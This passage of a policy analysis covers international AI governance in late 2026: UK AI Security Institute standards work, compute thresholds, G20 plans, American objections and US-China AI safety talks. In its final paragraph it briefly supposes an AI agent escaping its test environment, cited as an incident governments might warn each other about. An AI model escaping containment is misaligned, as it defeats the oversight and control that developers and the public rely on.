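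If the directors are right about self-improvement, testing a model shortly before release is too late, because the developer may already be using it to design a successor. A training threshold would also not count the compute a company used to run thousands of copies of a model that does AI research. Regulators would need to know how much compute a developer was devoting to AI research overall, which no current threshold measures.

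The AI Security Institute had already begun to turn its attention to earlier stages of development. On 12 October it published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which describes risks that now emerge while developers are still building a model. The institute wants to work with developers on practices that could later become formal standards, and is "not seeking to mandate requirements". It also lists the US centre among its partners.

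Downing Street promised that the institute would publish details of new international standards before the G20 summit in Miami in December. It does not appear to have done so by 4 December, so the October paper remains the best guide to what the standards might contain. Andrew Strait, who led the institute's work on societal resilience until August, told Politico that fully developed standards would take years.

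The Miami meeting is unlikely to settle much, because the United States is hosting, the war in Ukraine will probably dominate, and there is no separate session on AI. British officials plan to raise the four guardrails in private and leave detailed negotiation to 2027, although Burnham told MPs that November 2027 would be too late to agree safeguards. Some in his government want to start with standards that AI companies could largely supervise themselves, and pursue a formal treaty later. This would produce something sooner, but it would postpone the hard question of what happens to a company or country that ignores the standards.

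Britain has offered other countries the institute's expertise, and the latest budget put another £500 million into a package that includes frontier AI testing, cyber defence and protection for public services. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) describes the Dumfries House Principles, which the King launched on 4 December with executives from several AI companies present. The principles would give developers a proportionate share of responsibility for foreseeable harms, but their backers did not design them as a basis for regulation.

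### American objections and the talks with China

President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI, and argued that sovereign nations should cooperate by choice. In its July 2025 AI plan, the administration complained that international bodies had promoted burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for surveillance technology.

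Some of these objections are reasonable. Most of the companies that an international rule would restrict are American, so the United States would bear much of the burden of rules written largely by countries without such companies. It also has good reason to doubt that China would comply with a limit nobody can yet verify well. An international body might update its rules too slowly for a technology that changes every few months. A government that believes its lead makes the world safer will also hesitate to negotiate it away.

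The objections are much weaker against shared tests and definitions, which slow nobody down and which the US centre already works on with Britain. The disagreement is mostly over who writes international rules. The United States does not object to such rules in themselves, and its own November rule on rented chips governs which customers data centres in London and Kuala Lumpur may serve. The Compact therefore has a better chance if the United States helps draft it and can present it as agreed practice among sovereign states.

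Neither Britain nor the network can negotiate limits on the two leading countries, the United States and China, unless both take part. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement did not require anyone to count chips, or either country to let the other check its compliance.

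The United States and China arranged a new dialogue on AI safety for November 2026, just after the American rule on rented computing power, which makes compute a particularly difficult subject. If Washington proposed a shared register of large clusters, Beijing could reasonably ask whether American officials would use it to enforce export controls. A promise to use the information only for safety would be hard to believe while the United States was using similar records to deny China chips. The two countries could more easily begin by warning each other about serious incidents, since a warning that an AI agent has escaped its test environment doesn't have to reveal where a country's chips are or how many it owns.
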